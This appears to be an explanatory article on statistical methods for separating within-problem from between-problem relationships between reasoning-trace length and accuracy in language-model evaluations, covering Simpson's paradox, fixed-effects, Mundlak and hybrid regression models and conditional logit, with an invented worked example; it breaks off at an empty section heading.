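# Separating within-instance from between-instance effects in the evaluation of model explanations and reasoning traces

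## What goes wrong when attempts at different problems are pooled?

In the evaluation of language models, a within-instance effect is a difference among attempts at the same problem, and a between-instance effect is a difference between problems. A correlation computed over many attempts at many problems mixes the two. The distinction matters most in research on reasoning models, which are large language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. This working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) and ends in a final answer that a grader can mark right or wrong.

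A model picks each token partly at random, so two traces for the same problem will differ, and the answers may too. Each problem is an instance, and each sampled response to it is an attempt. Evaluators routinely collect several attempts per instance because an average over many attempts varies less than a single score. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more briefly, averages accuracy over 64 attempts at each question from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and over 10 attempts per question in its other tests.

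Trace length is an obvious thing to compare with accuracy. Generating tokens takes computing time, so the people paying for it want to know whether long traces are worth the money. Length is also easy to measure, and a program can count tokens before anyone knows whether the answer is right, which makes length tempting as a warning of failure. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) describes a common assumption in the field that longer thinking goes with better performance. The easy way to test this is to pool all the attempts, sort them by length and see how accuracy changes.

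### Difficulty affects both length and accuracy

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, 150 competition mathematics problems three times each. They pooled the 450 attempts and sorted them by length into ten equal groups. Accuracy was 93.3% in the third and fourth groups, where responses averaged roughly 250 to 320 words, and 44.4% in the last group, where they averaged about 4,500. They read an unusually long trace from this model as a sign that it is "struggling and getting worse".

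Maybe it is, but they also found that harder problems draw longer traces from all four models they studied, and the sorting doesn't prevent hard problems from collecting in the last group. Suppose a model solves easy problems nine times in ten with short traces and hard ones three times in ten with long traces, and that on any one problem its chance of success doesn't depend on how much it writes. Its longest attempts will still be mostly wrong, because they are mostly attempts at hard problems. Difficulty, meaning how likely this particular model is to fail the problem, is a confounder because it affects both length and accuracy. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that their own raw plots could show a spurious correlation, because harder questions may both need longer traces and have lower accuracy.

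Across problems, the correlation between response length and accuracy can be strong. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten responses per question from two small reasoning models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the correlation was about −0.7 for both models. Wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. Su and colleagues then asked whether the models wrote more because the questions were hard or failed the questions because they wrote more, which these figures don't settle.

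Sorting problems by their official difficulty level may not fully control for difficulty. On the commonsense benchmark *SCoRE* (2025), DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote shorter responses when it was right than when it was wrong, even within a single level. The benchmark's paper suggests that one reason is that problems within a level still differ in difficulty. Only attempts at the same problem are sure to be equally matched in difficulty.

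Length can also confound other measurements. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) studies the path that a model's internal states follow as it writes. Longer paths are less direct simply because they have more steps. On Codeforces programming problems, directness therefore fell with difficulty in both reasoning and ordinary models, and a difference between the two appeared only after adjusting for length.

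The amount of confounding will depend on the model and the test, since the link between difficulty and trace length does not always hold. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), small models were trained from scratch on the steps of A\*, a classic search algorithm, and the link disappeared on problems whose structure differed from the training problems.

### A worked example with twelve attempts

In an invented example, a model makes four attempts at each of three problems. Each attempt scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the scores are listed in order of attempt length.

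| Problem | Lengths (thousands of tokens) | Correctness | Mean length | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 6.5 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 10.5 | 0.25 |

A slope is the change in the share correct for each extra thousand tokens. Least squares calculates it by multiplying each attempt's deviation from the mean length by its deviation from the mean correctness, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared length deviations.

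The pooled slope uses the means of all twelve attempts, which are 6.5 thousand tokens and an accuracy of 0.5. The products of the deviations sum to −3 and the squared token deviations sum to 143, so the slope is $-3/143 = -0.021$. Each extra thousand tokens is associated with a drop in accuracy of about two percentage points, and an analyst with only this number would conclude that long traces are slightly bad.

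The within-instance slope uses each attempt's deviations from its own problem's mean length and mean accuracy. The squared length deviations sum to 5 for each problem, or 15 in total. The products of the length and accuracy deviations sum to 1.5 for the easy problem, 2 for the medium one and 1.5 for the hard one, or 5 in total. The slope is $5/15 = +0.333$. Among attempts at the same problem, each extra thousand tokens is associated with accuracy 33 percentage points *higher*.

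The between-instance slope uses only the three pairs of averages. Accuracy drops by 0.25 for every 4 thousand tokens of mean length, so the slope is −0.0625 per thousand tokens.

The three results fit together exactly. The squares of 143 split into 15 within problems and 128 between them, and the products of −3 split into +5 and −8. Hence

$$-\frac{3}{143} = \frac{15}{143}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right) + \frac{128}{143}\left(-\frac{1}{16}\right).$$

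The pooled slope is a weighted average, with about 10% of the weight on the within slope and 90% on the between slope. The weights depend only on how much the lengths vary within and between problems. If the evaluator chose problems whose average lengths differed more, the pooled slope would move toward the between slope, even if the model's behavior on each problem stayed the same. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different pooled slopes without either making a calculation error.

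The signs in this example were chosen to produce a reversal and are not typical of real models. *Re²* (2026), which trains models to abandon a bad start and solve the problem afresh, uses 128 responses per problem and finds that longer responses are less accurate both across the dataset and within individual problems. When the two slopes share a sign, pooling distorts the size of the estimate, which is harder to notice than a wrong sign.

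### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

The twelve attempts are an example of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule described the effect around 1900, and the name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson.

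In Simpson's own example, 20 of 40 treated patients recovered and so did 6 of 12 untreated patients, so the treatment seemed useless. But men and women each recovered more often with it. Among men, 8 of 13 recovered with the treatment and 4 of 7 without it; among women, 12 of 27 recovered with it and 2 of 5 without it. The pooled rates were equal because women, who recovered less often whether or not they were treated, made up most of the treated patients but a minority of the untreated. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a case closer to problem difficulty, in which one treatment for kidney stones had the higher recovery rate overall, but the other had the higher rate both among patients with small stones and among patients with large ones.

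The reversal can occur only if the grouping variable is related to both of the other variables. If a model wrote equally long traces on easy and hard problems, difficulty could not reverse the association. The earlier example of a model whose luck is unrelated to trace length is a special case called Yule's association paradox, in which two variables are unassociated within every group but associated when the groups are pooled.

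The ecological fallacy is a mistake about the same kind of data from the other end: someone has only group averages and draws conclusions about individuals. The classic demonstration is from 1950. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, took the 1930 United States census and compared foreign birth with illiteracy. Among individuals the correlation was +0.118; about 10% of the foreign-born could not read and write, against 3% of the native-born. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage foreign-born and the percentage illiterate was −0.526, and across nine larger regions it was −0.619. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, although immigrants were more often illiterate. (The usual explanation is that immigrants settled where schooling was good.)

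Robinson also gave the formula that ties the correlations together. Write $r$ for the correlation over all individuals, $r_w$ for the correlation within groups, $r_e$ for the correlation between group averages, and $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ for the shares of each variable's variance that lie between groups. Then

$$r_e = \frac{r - r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2)}}{\eta_X\,\eta_Y}.$$

In the invented example, $r$ is −0.14 and $r_w$ is +0.82. About 90% of the variance in length and 17% of the variance in correctness lie between problems, and the formula gives an $r_e$ of exactly −1, a perfect negative relationship among the three problem averages. Someone who saw only those averages could easily infer that longer attempts are worse, even though the longest attempt at every problem is right and the shortest is wrong.

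In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the faithfulness of reasoning traces, the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the answer. They replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. On knowledge questions in eight languages, the average fall was larger in languages where the models were less confident (a correlation of −0.97), but within a language the correlation was −0.01. A safety auditor who applied the language averages to single answers, trusting a trace more whenever the model seemed unsure, would be relying on a pattern that is absent within languages. Even the within-language figure pools different questions, so it is not a same-problem comparison.

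### Choosing the comparison that fits the decision

The within slope and the between slope are both real, and which one matters depends on the decision a person has to make.

A company that runs a cheap model and can send some problems to a bigger, more expensive one needs the between slope, because it needs to know which problems the cheap model is likely to fail. In the example, the problem with the longest traces on average is also the one the model fails three times in four, so long average length is a good reason to send a problem to the bigger model, whether or not length causes the failures. If the company used the within slope instead, it would send the problem with the shortest traces, which the cheap model already handles best.

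Now suppose the company has four answers to one problem and must pick one. Difficulty is the same for all four, so only the within slope is useful. In the example, picking the longest attempt gets all three problems right, while picking the shortest, which is what someone following the pooled slope would do, gets none. Hassid and colleagues use this kind of comparison in a real method. They run several attempts at a question in parallel, stop them all once the first few have finished thinking, and take a majority vote among those that finished. The method relies on shorter attempts at the same question being better, the opposite of the invented example.

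The pooled slope also has a narrow use, for a forecaster who sees a single attempt at a problem drawn at random from the same mix and knows only the attempt's length.

There is a further decision that neither slope can settle, which is whether to make the model think for longer or cut it short. So a claim that "length goes with accuracy" could be an answer to any of three questions:

1. Across problems: does the model do worse on the problems where it writes more?
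2. Within a problem: are the longer attempts at one problem right more or less often than the shorter ones?
3. Under a change: if someone made the model write more or less on a given problem, would its accuracy change?

Regression models can estimate the slopes behind the first two questions from ordinary records of attempts. The third question is about an intervention, and holding the problem fixed does not answer it. Su and colleagues overstate what their same-question analysis does when they say it keeps all other factors constant. Attempts at the same question still differ in how they begin, for instance, and *Re²* proposes that a poor beginning makes the model write more and leaves it unlikely to recover. If that is right, cutting such an attempt short would probably not correct its answer.

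The twelve invented attempts have the same gap. Their table can't show what would have happened if an experimenter had forced the failed 1,000-token attempt at the easy problem to run to 4,000 tokens. The extra work might have made it succeed. But the model may instead write out a full solution when it has already found the way to the answer, in which case padding a failed attempt would not help.

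Choosing what to split the data by also requires causal knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of birth control pills, which can promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but can also prevent them by preventing pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. A researcher who wants to measure the pill's total effect should not split the women by whether they are pregnant, because that removes the effect that works through pregnancy. Splitting attempts by problem avoids this risk, since the problem is set before the model generates the first token and the length of the trace cannot change it. But splitting them by something that arises during the trace, such as the number of times the model backtracks, may remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

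## How do fixed-effects, Mundlak and hybrid models separate the two comparisons?

Economists encountered this problem when studying farms. A harvest depends on how much labor a farmer uses and on the quality of the soil, which the farmer knows and the economist does not. If farmers with better soil also use more labor, a comparison across farms mixes the effects of labor and soil. Arellano (2009), in *Static Panel Data Models*, uses this example, which goes back to work by Yair Mundlak in 1961, to introduce the remedy of following each farm for several seasons and comparing it only with itself. Because a farm's soil stays the same, it can't explain differences between that farm's harvests. Economists call such repeated records panel data, and Hausman and Taylor (1981), in *Panel Data and Unobservable Individual Effects*, describe controlling for hidden differences between units as an important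 purpose of combining such records.

In the evaluation of reasoning traces, problems correspond to farms, attempts to seasons, and difficulty to soil. The same regression models apply with little change.

### Where the weights in the pooled slope come from

Let $x_{ij}$ be the length of attempt $j$ at problem $i$, in thousands of tokens, and let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. Write $\bar x_i$ for the average length at problem $i$ and $\bar x$ for the average over everything. Each attempt's distance from the overall average splits into two parts:

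$$x_{ij}-\bar x = (x_{ij}-\bar x_i) + (\bar x_i-\bar x).$$

Squaring both sides and adding up over all attempts gives a within-problem sum of squares, $W_{xx}$, and a between-problem sum, $B_{xx}$. The cross terms vanish because the deviations within any one problem add up to zero. The products of length and correctness split the same way, into $W_{xy}$ and $B_{xy}$. With $b_W = W_{xy}/W_{xx}$ and $b_B = B_{xy}/B_{xx}$, the pooled slope is

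$$b_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{W_{xy}+B_{xy}}{W_{xx}+B_{xx}} = w\,b_W + (1-w)\,b_B, \qquad w = \frac{W_{xx}}{W_{xx}+B_{xx}}.$$

So $w$ is the within-instance share of the variation in length, 15/143 for the twelve invented attempts.

### Fixed effects

A fixed-effects model gives each problem its own intercept:

$$y_{ij} = a_i + b\,x_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

The intercept $a_i$ covers everything about the problem that affects accuracy and is the same for every attempt, such as its difficulty, an ambiguous wording or a mistake in the answer key. Averaging the equation over the attempts at problem $i$ gives $\bar y_i = a_i + b\,\bar x_i + \bar e_i$. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $a_i$:

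$$y_{ij}-\bar y_i = b\,(x_{ij}-\bar x_i) + (e_{ij}-\bar e_i).$$

Least squares on these deviations gives a slope of $W_{xy}/W_{xx}$, which is $5/15 = 0.333$ in the example. A regression on the original data with a dummy variable for each problem (1 for attempts at that problem, 0 for all others) gives the same slope.

Along with $a_i$, the subtraction removes anything that is constant across the attempts at a problem, such as its topic or official difficulty level, so the model can't estimate its effect. Differences between attempts at the same problem, such as a poor start, remain in $e_{ij}$ and can still bias the slope.

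Statisticians who work with multilevel models often use "fixed effect" for any ordinary regression coefficient. Here the term always means one free intercept per problem.

### The random intercept and its assumption

A random-intercept model looks almost the same:

$$y_{ij} = a + b\,x_{ij} + u_i + e_{ij}.$$

A random-effects model treats each problem's intercept $u_i$ as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_u^2$. The analyst estimates one variance instead of many separate intercepts, and can include the problem's topic as a predictor. But the random-effects model requires $u_i$ to be uncorrelated with length. Since $u_i$ mostly reflects difficulty, this amounts to assuming that the model being evaluated writes no more on hard problems than on easy ones. Zhai and colleagues found that all four models they studied wrote more on harder problems.

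When the assumption fails, the estimate mixes the two slopes. With $n$ attempts at every problem and attempt-level variance $\sigma_e^2$, the estimate is

$$b_{RI} = \frac{W_{xy}+t\,B_{xy}}{W_{xx}+t\,B_{xx}}, \qquad t = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2+n\,\sigma_u^2}.$$

If problems differ only in length, $t$ is 1 and the result is the pooled slope. As their other differences grow, $t$ approaches 0 and the result approaches the fixed-effects slope. In the example, the slope is $(5-8t)/(15+128t)$. When the two variances are equal, $t$ is 1/5 and the slope is +0.084, a quarter of the within slope. With 64 attempts per problem and the same spread of lengths, it would be +0.287. More attempts therefore reduce the mixing but never remove it completely.

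The analyst has to estimate the two variances from the data. The usual method measures how far the problem averages scatter around the between-problem line, then subtracts the scatter that chance differences between attempts would produce. In the example, the three averages lie exactly on their line, so the estimate of $\sigma_u^2$ is −0.026, although a variance cannot be negative. Arulampalam (2006), in lecture slides on these estimators, advises setting such an estimate to zero but warns that the model is probably misspecified. Setting it to zero makes $t$ equal to 1 and gives the pooled slope, −0.021. A researcher could therefore accurately report fitting a random intercept for every problem when the published slope is the pooled one.

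Feng and colleagues fitted a logistic version of this model, with a random intercept for each question and the raw trace measure as the predictor. They treat its agreement with their analysis of deviations from question means as a second line of evidence. Their 16 attempts per question probably keep the mixing of within-question and between-question effects modest. But the random-intercept model uses the same traces as the deviation analysis and relies on a stronger assumption, which their own warning about harder questions gives reason to doubt, so it adds little evidence.

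### Mundlak's extra term and the hybrid model

Mundlak (1978), in *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data*, proposed a simple repair. If the problem effect may be related to average length, put that relationship in the model. Replace the old $u_i$ with $g\,\bar x_i + u_i$, where the new $u_i$ is whatever average length does not account for:

$$y_{ij} = a + b_W\,x_{ij} + g\,\bar x_i + u_i + e_{ij}.$$

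In a multiple regression, the coefficient on one predictor depends only on the part of that predictor that the others can't reproduce. The average $\bar x_i$ reproduces everything in $x_{ij}$ except the deviation $x_{ij}-\bar x_i$, so the coefficient on $x_{ij}$ is the fixed-effects slope, $W_{xy}/W_{xx}$, and no longer depends on $t$. Baltagi and Wansbeek (2025), in *The Basics of the Mundlak and Chamberlain Projections*, call this equality "one of the best-known results in panel data econometrics".

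To see what $g$ means, average the equation over the attempts at each problem. The slope on $\bar x_i$ is then $b_W + g$. This must be the between slope, so

$$g = b_B - b_W = -\tfrac{1}{16}-\tfrac{1}{3} = -0.396.$$

If two attempts have equal length but come from problems whose average lengths differ by a thousand tokens, the fitted accuracy is 40 percentage points lower for the attempt at the problem with the longer average. Part of the reason is that this attempt is relatively short for its problem, and in the example such attempts do worse. $g$ is easily misread as the between slope, which here would make the between-problem drop in accuracy look six times as large as it is.

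The hybrid model, also called the within-between model, avoids that misreading by rearranging the same equation:

$$y_{ij} = a + b_W\,(x_{ij}-\bar x_i) + b_B\,\bar x_i + u_i + e_{ij}.$$

For the twelve attempts, the fitted line is $0.906 + 0.333\,(x_{ij}-\bar x_i) - 0.0625\,\bar x_i$. The predictions are identical to those of the Mundlak model, but both slopes now appear directly, each with its own standard error.

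*Within- and between-cluster effects in generalized linear mixed models* (Schunck and Perales, 2017) illustrates the models by relating age to weekly working hours in survey records of 4,709 American women between 1968 and 1988. As a woman aged by a year, her weekly hours fell by 0.024 on average, but women whose average age in the data was a year higher worked 0.055 hours more. The plain random-intercept model estimated a single age effect of −0.010 hours, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone who fitted only that model would have concluded that age hardly mattered and missed that the within-woman and between-woman effects had opposite signs.

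The equality between the Mundlak and fixed-effects estimates may fail when the errors of one period carry over into the next, as Baltagi and Liu (2026) show in *The Mundlak Estimator in a Panel Data Model with Serially Correlated Error Component Disturbances*. Attempts that a model samples independently have no time order, so this problem should not affect them. It could affect an evaluation in which the model sees its earlier attempts before it tries again.

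### Testing whether the two slopes differ

If $g$ is zero, the two slopes are equal, and the plain random-intercept estimate is better because it is more precise: it also uses the variation between problems. A researcher can test whether $g$ is zero by dividing its estimate by its standard error.

Economists more often use a test from Hausman (1976), *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, which compares two estimates of the same slope. The random-intercept estimate is the most precise available if its assumption holds, but is biased if it fails. The fixed-effects estimate is less precise but remains unbiased either way, so a large gap between the two is evidence against the assumption. Judging whether the gap is large requires its variance, which Hausman proved equals the fixed-effects variance minus the random-intercept variance. The proof relies on the gap being uncorrelated with the random-intercept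 estimate. If they were correlated, adding a small multiple of the gap to that estimate would make it more precise, which is impossible because it is already as precise as possible.

In a linear model with one predictor, it takes one line to show that Hausman's test and the test of $g$ are the same. The random-intercept slope is a weighted average, with some weight $\lambda$ on the within slope, so

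$$b_{RI}-b_W = \lambda b_W + (1-\lambda)b_B - b_W = (1-\lambda)\,g.$$

Hausman's gap is $g$ multiplied by a constant, and dividing the gap by its standard error cancels the constant. Arellano credits the general proof to Hausman and Taylor.

For accuracy data, the test of $g$ is still the safer choice. Hausman's subtraction of variances is valid only if the random-intercept estimate is the most precise one, which requires the errors to have the same variance everywhere. Right-or-wrong outcomes can't meet this requirement because their variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time and 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten. Schunck and Perales point out that the test of $g$ also works with standard errors that allow for unequal variances.

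Hausman distinguishes two kinds of nonsignificant result. A small estimate with a small standard error supports the assumption, but the standard error can also be so large that the test had little power. The second case is likely on a small benchmark, because the precision of $b_B$ depends mainly on the number of problems. With twenty problems, running a hundred more attempts at each would barely improve that precision.

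### Right and wrong answers

The models so far fit straight lines to an outcome that can only be 0 or 1. For the longest attempt at the easy problem in the example, the fitted accuracy is 125%. Logistic regression prevents this by fitting a line to the log-odds of success:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i + b\,x_{ij}.$$

Subtracting problem means no longer removes $a_i$, because the probability is a nonlinear function of the intercept. Using a dummy variable for each problem instead exaggerates $b$ when there are few attempts per problem. The model estimates each intercept from that problem's attempts alone, so adding more problems does not make the intercepts more accurate, and in a logistic model their errors bias the estimate of $b$. Statisticians call this the incidental parameters problem.

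With two attempts per problem, the estimated slope is twice the correct size, however many problems the evaluator adds. Suppose a problem has a wrong attempt of length $x_1$ and a right one of length $x_2$, and let $\Lambda(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For any given $b$, the best-fitting intercept makes the two predicted probabilities add up to 1, so $a_i = -b(x_1+x_2)/2$. The predicted probability that the second attempt succeeds is then $\Lambda\big(b(x_2-x_1)/2\big)$. But if exactly one of the two attempts succeeds, the true probability that it is the second is $\Lambda\big(b(x_2-x_1)\big)$, without the division by two, so the estimated slope has to double to fit the data. The exaggeration shrinks as the number of attempts per problem grows.

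Conditional logit avoids the intercepts altogether. It takes the number of right answers at each problem as given and models which attempts they were. If $k$ attempts are right, the probability that it is these particular $k$ is

$$\frac{\exp\big(b\sum_{j\in R}x_{ij}\big)}{\sum_{S}\exp\big(b\sum_{j\in S}x_{ij}\big)},$$

where $R$ is the set of right attempts and $S$ runs over every possible set of $k$ attempts. The intercept would multiply every term, top and bottom, by the same factor $e^{k a_i}$, so it cancels. A problem with only right or only wrong attempts has just one possible set and tells us nothing about $b$.

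At the easy problem, the three right attempts have lengths 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 9. The other possible trios add up to 8, 7 and 6, so the probability is

$$\frac{e^{9b}}{e^{9b}+e^{8b}+e^{7b}+e^{6b}}.$$

This keeps rising toward 1 as $b$ grows. The same happens at the other two problems, because the correct attempts are always the longest. Conditional logit therefore has no finite estimate here, which is a hazard in small datasets. If the easy problem's one failure had been the 2,000-token attempt rather than the 1,000-token one, conditional logit would give a slope of 1.42, so each extra thousand tokens would multiply the odds of success by about four. Using a dummy variable for each problem would give 2.16 on the same twelve attempts, which would multiply the odds by nearly nine.

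A hybrid logistic model includes $x_{ij}-\bar x_i$ and $\bar x_i$ in the log-odds equation along with a random intercept, but its within slope only approximates the conditional one. The model assumes that the problem effects depend on the lengths only through their average, and linearly. Schunck and Perales, drawing on work by Brumback and colleagues, warn that the estimates can be biased when this assumption is false. It could well be false for reasoning traces, for example if lengths vary most between attempts on the hardest problems.

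In their survey example, with full-time work as the outcome, the problem had only a small effect on the estimate. The slope for being married was −0.438 in the hybrid model and −0.427 in conditional logit. They suggest adding the square and cube of the average as predictors and testing whether these terms matter. Comparing the within slope before and after adding them is a poor check, because adding predictors to a logistic model rescales all its coefficients.

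### Slopes that vary, several models, and standard errors

All of these models estimate a single within slope shared by all problems, although extra length might go with success on some problems and with failure on others. The fixed-effects slope is then an average of the problems' separate slopes, each weighted by that problem's sum of squared length deviations. In the example, the three slopes are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and the weights are equal, so the fixed-effects slope is 0.333. In real data, the absolute variation in length tends to be larger for problems with longer traces, so a few problems with very long traces can dominate the average.

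A random-slope model lets the within slope differ from problem to problem and estimates how much it varies. When Schunck and Perales allowed this for age, the average within slope changed from −0.024 to −0.014 and was no longer significant. The standard deviation of the individual slopes was about 0.7, roughly fifty times the average. Some women's hours rose substantially with age while others' fell, which a single slope could not show. With random slopes, the Mundlak and hybrid versions are no longer equivalent, so an analyst has to report which one they used.

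Evaluations often include several AI models, and some models write more than others on every problem. To account for this, the regression can include an intercept for each AI model as well as each problem, which statisticians call crossed effects. Baltagi (2023) shows that Mundlak's result extends to this case if the regression includes both sets of averages, by problem and by AI model. But a shared problem intercept assumes that the problem is harder or easier by the same amount for every model. If a problem is hard only for the weaker models, and those models also write more, the estimate is confounded again. An intercept for each pairing of AI model and problem removes this confounding, provided that each model attempts each problem more than once. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) had only one trace per model and problem, so its within-problem slope for AI systems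 compares different models with each other.

Standard errors should usually be clustered by problem, which treats the problem, not the attempt, as the independent unit. For a fixed-effects slope, one multiplies each attempt's length deviation by its residual, adds the products within each problem, squares the totals, and adds the squares across problems. Dividing the square root of that sum by $W_{xx}$ gives the clustered standard error. It remains valid when attempts at a problem have related errors or when some problems are noisier than others.

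The clustered standard error needs many problems. In the example, the ordinary standard error of the within slope is 0.083, while the clustered one, without a small-sample correction, is 0.027. The lower number isn't evidence of precision, because three problem totals are far too few to estimate a variance from.

### Correctness on length, or length on correctness

Some studies reverse the regression. Wang, for instance, predicts the logarithm of length from whether the attempt was correct. The resulting coefficient measures something different from the coefficient when length predicts correctness, and taking the reciprocal of one does not give the other.

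In the example, the within slope of correctness on length is 0.333. Predicting length from correctness instead gives a slope of $W_{xy}/W_{yy} = 5/2.5 = 2$, so right attempts are on average 2,000 tokens longer than wrong ones at the same problem. This slope is smaller than 3, the reciprocal of 0.333, because the product of the two slopes is the squared within-problem correlation, which is 0.667 here. The slopes would be reciprocals only if the correlation were perfect.

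Using log length changes the coefficient again, to 0.498, which means right attempts are about 65% longer than wrong ones at the same problem. The easy problem accounts for 64% of the sum of products behind this coefficient, compared with 30% when length is in tokens, because going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens is a much larger proportional change than going from 9,000 to 12,000. The reversed regression also gives more weight to problems with an even mix of right and wrong answers, rather than to problems whose lengths vary widely. Studies that run the regression in different directions can be compared cautiously on the sign of the coefficient, but not on its size.

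### Fixed effects or hybrid?

Economists tend to use fixed effects by default, while many researchers who study pupils within schools or voters within districts prefer multilevel models such as the hybrid. In the linear case, both approaches give the same within slope, so the dispute is about the rest of the model. Mundlak wrote in 1978 that "there is only one estimator" and that the rest of the literature was based on "an imaginary difference".

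Bell and Jones (2015), in *Explaining Fixed Effects*, argue that a well-specified random-effects model (the hybrid) does everything fixed effects can and more. Their best example comes from a well-known econometrics textbook, in which a study of schooling and wages fails the Hausman test. The textbook therefore uses fixed effects, but notes that this unfortunately removes the effect of schooling, which does not change over time in the sample. Bell and Jones think this misreads the test. They take a failed test to mean that the within and between slopes differ, and that the sensible response is to estimate both. An evaluator who wants to know which problems to send to a more expensive model would have the same difficulty with fixed effects, which remove the comparison between problems.

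The best argument against relying on the between slope is that it absorbs every unmeasured difference between problems. Adding $\bar x_i$ protects $b_W$ from those differences but not $b_B$. Bell and Jones acknowledge this, and their simulations show it. The hybrid's within slope matched fixed effects and was almost exactly right, but the estimated effect of a group-level variable correlated with omitted factors was off by about a quarter on average. Schunck and Perales report that, from the perspective of panel research, it is questionable whether between effects are of much interest. The sociologist Paul Allison recommends the hybrid model but rejects the idea that random effects are nearly always preferable outside experiments.

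Fixed-effects models have another advantage when answers are scored right or wrong, because conditional logit needs no assumption about how the problem effects are distributed. With only a few attempts per problem, conditional logit is the better choice for the within slope, and a separate regression on the problem averages can estimate the between slope. For continuous outcomes, such as a confidence score, the hybrid model estimates the within slope just as well and also provides the between slope, as long as there are enough problems to estimate the variance of the problem effects.

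The bias in $b_B$ matters less for forecasting than for measuring an effect, a distinction Arellano draws, as long as new problems resemble the old ones. But forecasting requires the average length of attempts at each new problem, and an average over two or three attempts is noisy. That noise comes from variation within problems, so with few attempts the estimated between slope moves closer to the within slope.

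## What data does a same-problem comparison need?

A same-problem comparison needs at least two attempts at each problem, and the attempts must differ in length. With only one attempt per problem, each attempt's length equals its problem's average length. Every deviation from that average is then zero, so the data can't be used to estimate the within-problem slope, however many problems the evaluator adds.

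Some models vary the length of their traces less than others. Zhai and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 and a distilled version of it may write a short trace on one attempt at a problem and a long one on the next, while QwQ and Qwen3 keep to a stable default length no matter how easily they reach the answer. Estimating a within-problem slope with the same precision for QwQ or Qwen3 would therefore take more attempts.

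### Problems with only right or only wrong answers

The outcome also has to vary among attempts at the same problem. Conditional logit drops problems whose attempts are all right or all wrong. A linear fixed-effects regression keeps them, and they pull its slope toward zero because their length deviations add to $W_{xx}$ but their correctness deviations are all zero and add nothing to $W_{xy}$.

A problem the model never solves can greatly reduce the within slope if its traces vary widely in length, even though the relationship at the other problems is unchanged. Suppose the model in the twelve-attempt example also fails all four attempts at a fourth problem. If the traces from those attempts are 13, 14, 15 and 16 thousand tokens long, $W_{xx}$ rises from 15 to 20 and the within slope falls from 0.333 to 0.25. If they are 12, 16, 20 and 24 thousand tokens long, $W_{xx}$ rises to 95 and the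 slope falls to 0.053.

Beck (2018), in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effect*, analyzes this shrinkage for political scientists. His example asks whether democracies are more likely to have leaders with graduate degrees. Across 1,146 yearly observations of countries, a linear model with an intercept for each country estimated a difference of 26 percentage points. Dropping the 190 observations from countries where no leader had such a degree raised the estimate to 29.5 points. A logistic model, which drops those countries automatically, gave 29.7 points. Beck recommends reporting the linear estimate with and without those countries.

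Dropping problems also changes the slope in a linear model. Suppose the model being evaluated solves each problem in a set one time in ten. With four attempts at each, only about 34% of the problems will have both right and wrong answers. All of $W_{xy}$ comes from that 34%, so if lengths vary equally on all the problems, discarding the rest multiplies the slope by about 2.9. With 16 attempts at each, about 81% have both and the factor is about 1.2. The linear slope from mixed-outcome problems therefore depends on the number of attempts per problem. Conditional logit avoids this because it conditions on the number of right answers to each problem.

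Feng and colleagues removed questions with uniform outcomes because "they provide no signal". Such questions add no information to a conditional logit, but Feng and colleagues correlated deviations from question means, and keeping the questions would have pulled the correlation toward zero.

With either method, the evidence of a relationship comes from problems the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and these differ from model to model. Su and colleagues tested two models on 7,500 MATH questions, and one had mixed outcomes on 1,424 of them and the other on 3,122. A difference between two models' within-problem slopes may therefore come from differences in the questions used to estimate them. For example, *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports that wrong responses were 5,541 tokens longer than right responses to the same problem for one small model and 5,910 tokens longer for a larger one.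 Both models started with the same 150 problems, but the sets left after removing problems that a model always solved or always failed were probably different.

An evaluator should count mixed-outcome problems, those with at least one success and one failure, separately for each model. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, ran five models five times each on 607 mathematics problems that experts had written to be too hard for current systems. They found 517 mixed-outcome problems, but that count pools the five models. It would include a problem that one model always solves and the others always fail, even though no single model has mixed outcomes on it.

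Average accuracy doesn't show how many problems have mixed outcomes either. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent at each question on word problems about simple tables than on judging whether arguments were valid, and their accuracy on the word problems varied more from question to question. The argument task is therefore more useful for a same-problem comparison, which needs problems with mixed outcomes.

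### Averages over a few attempts

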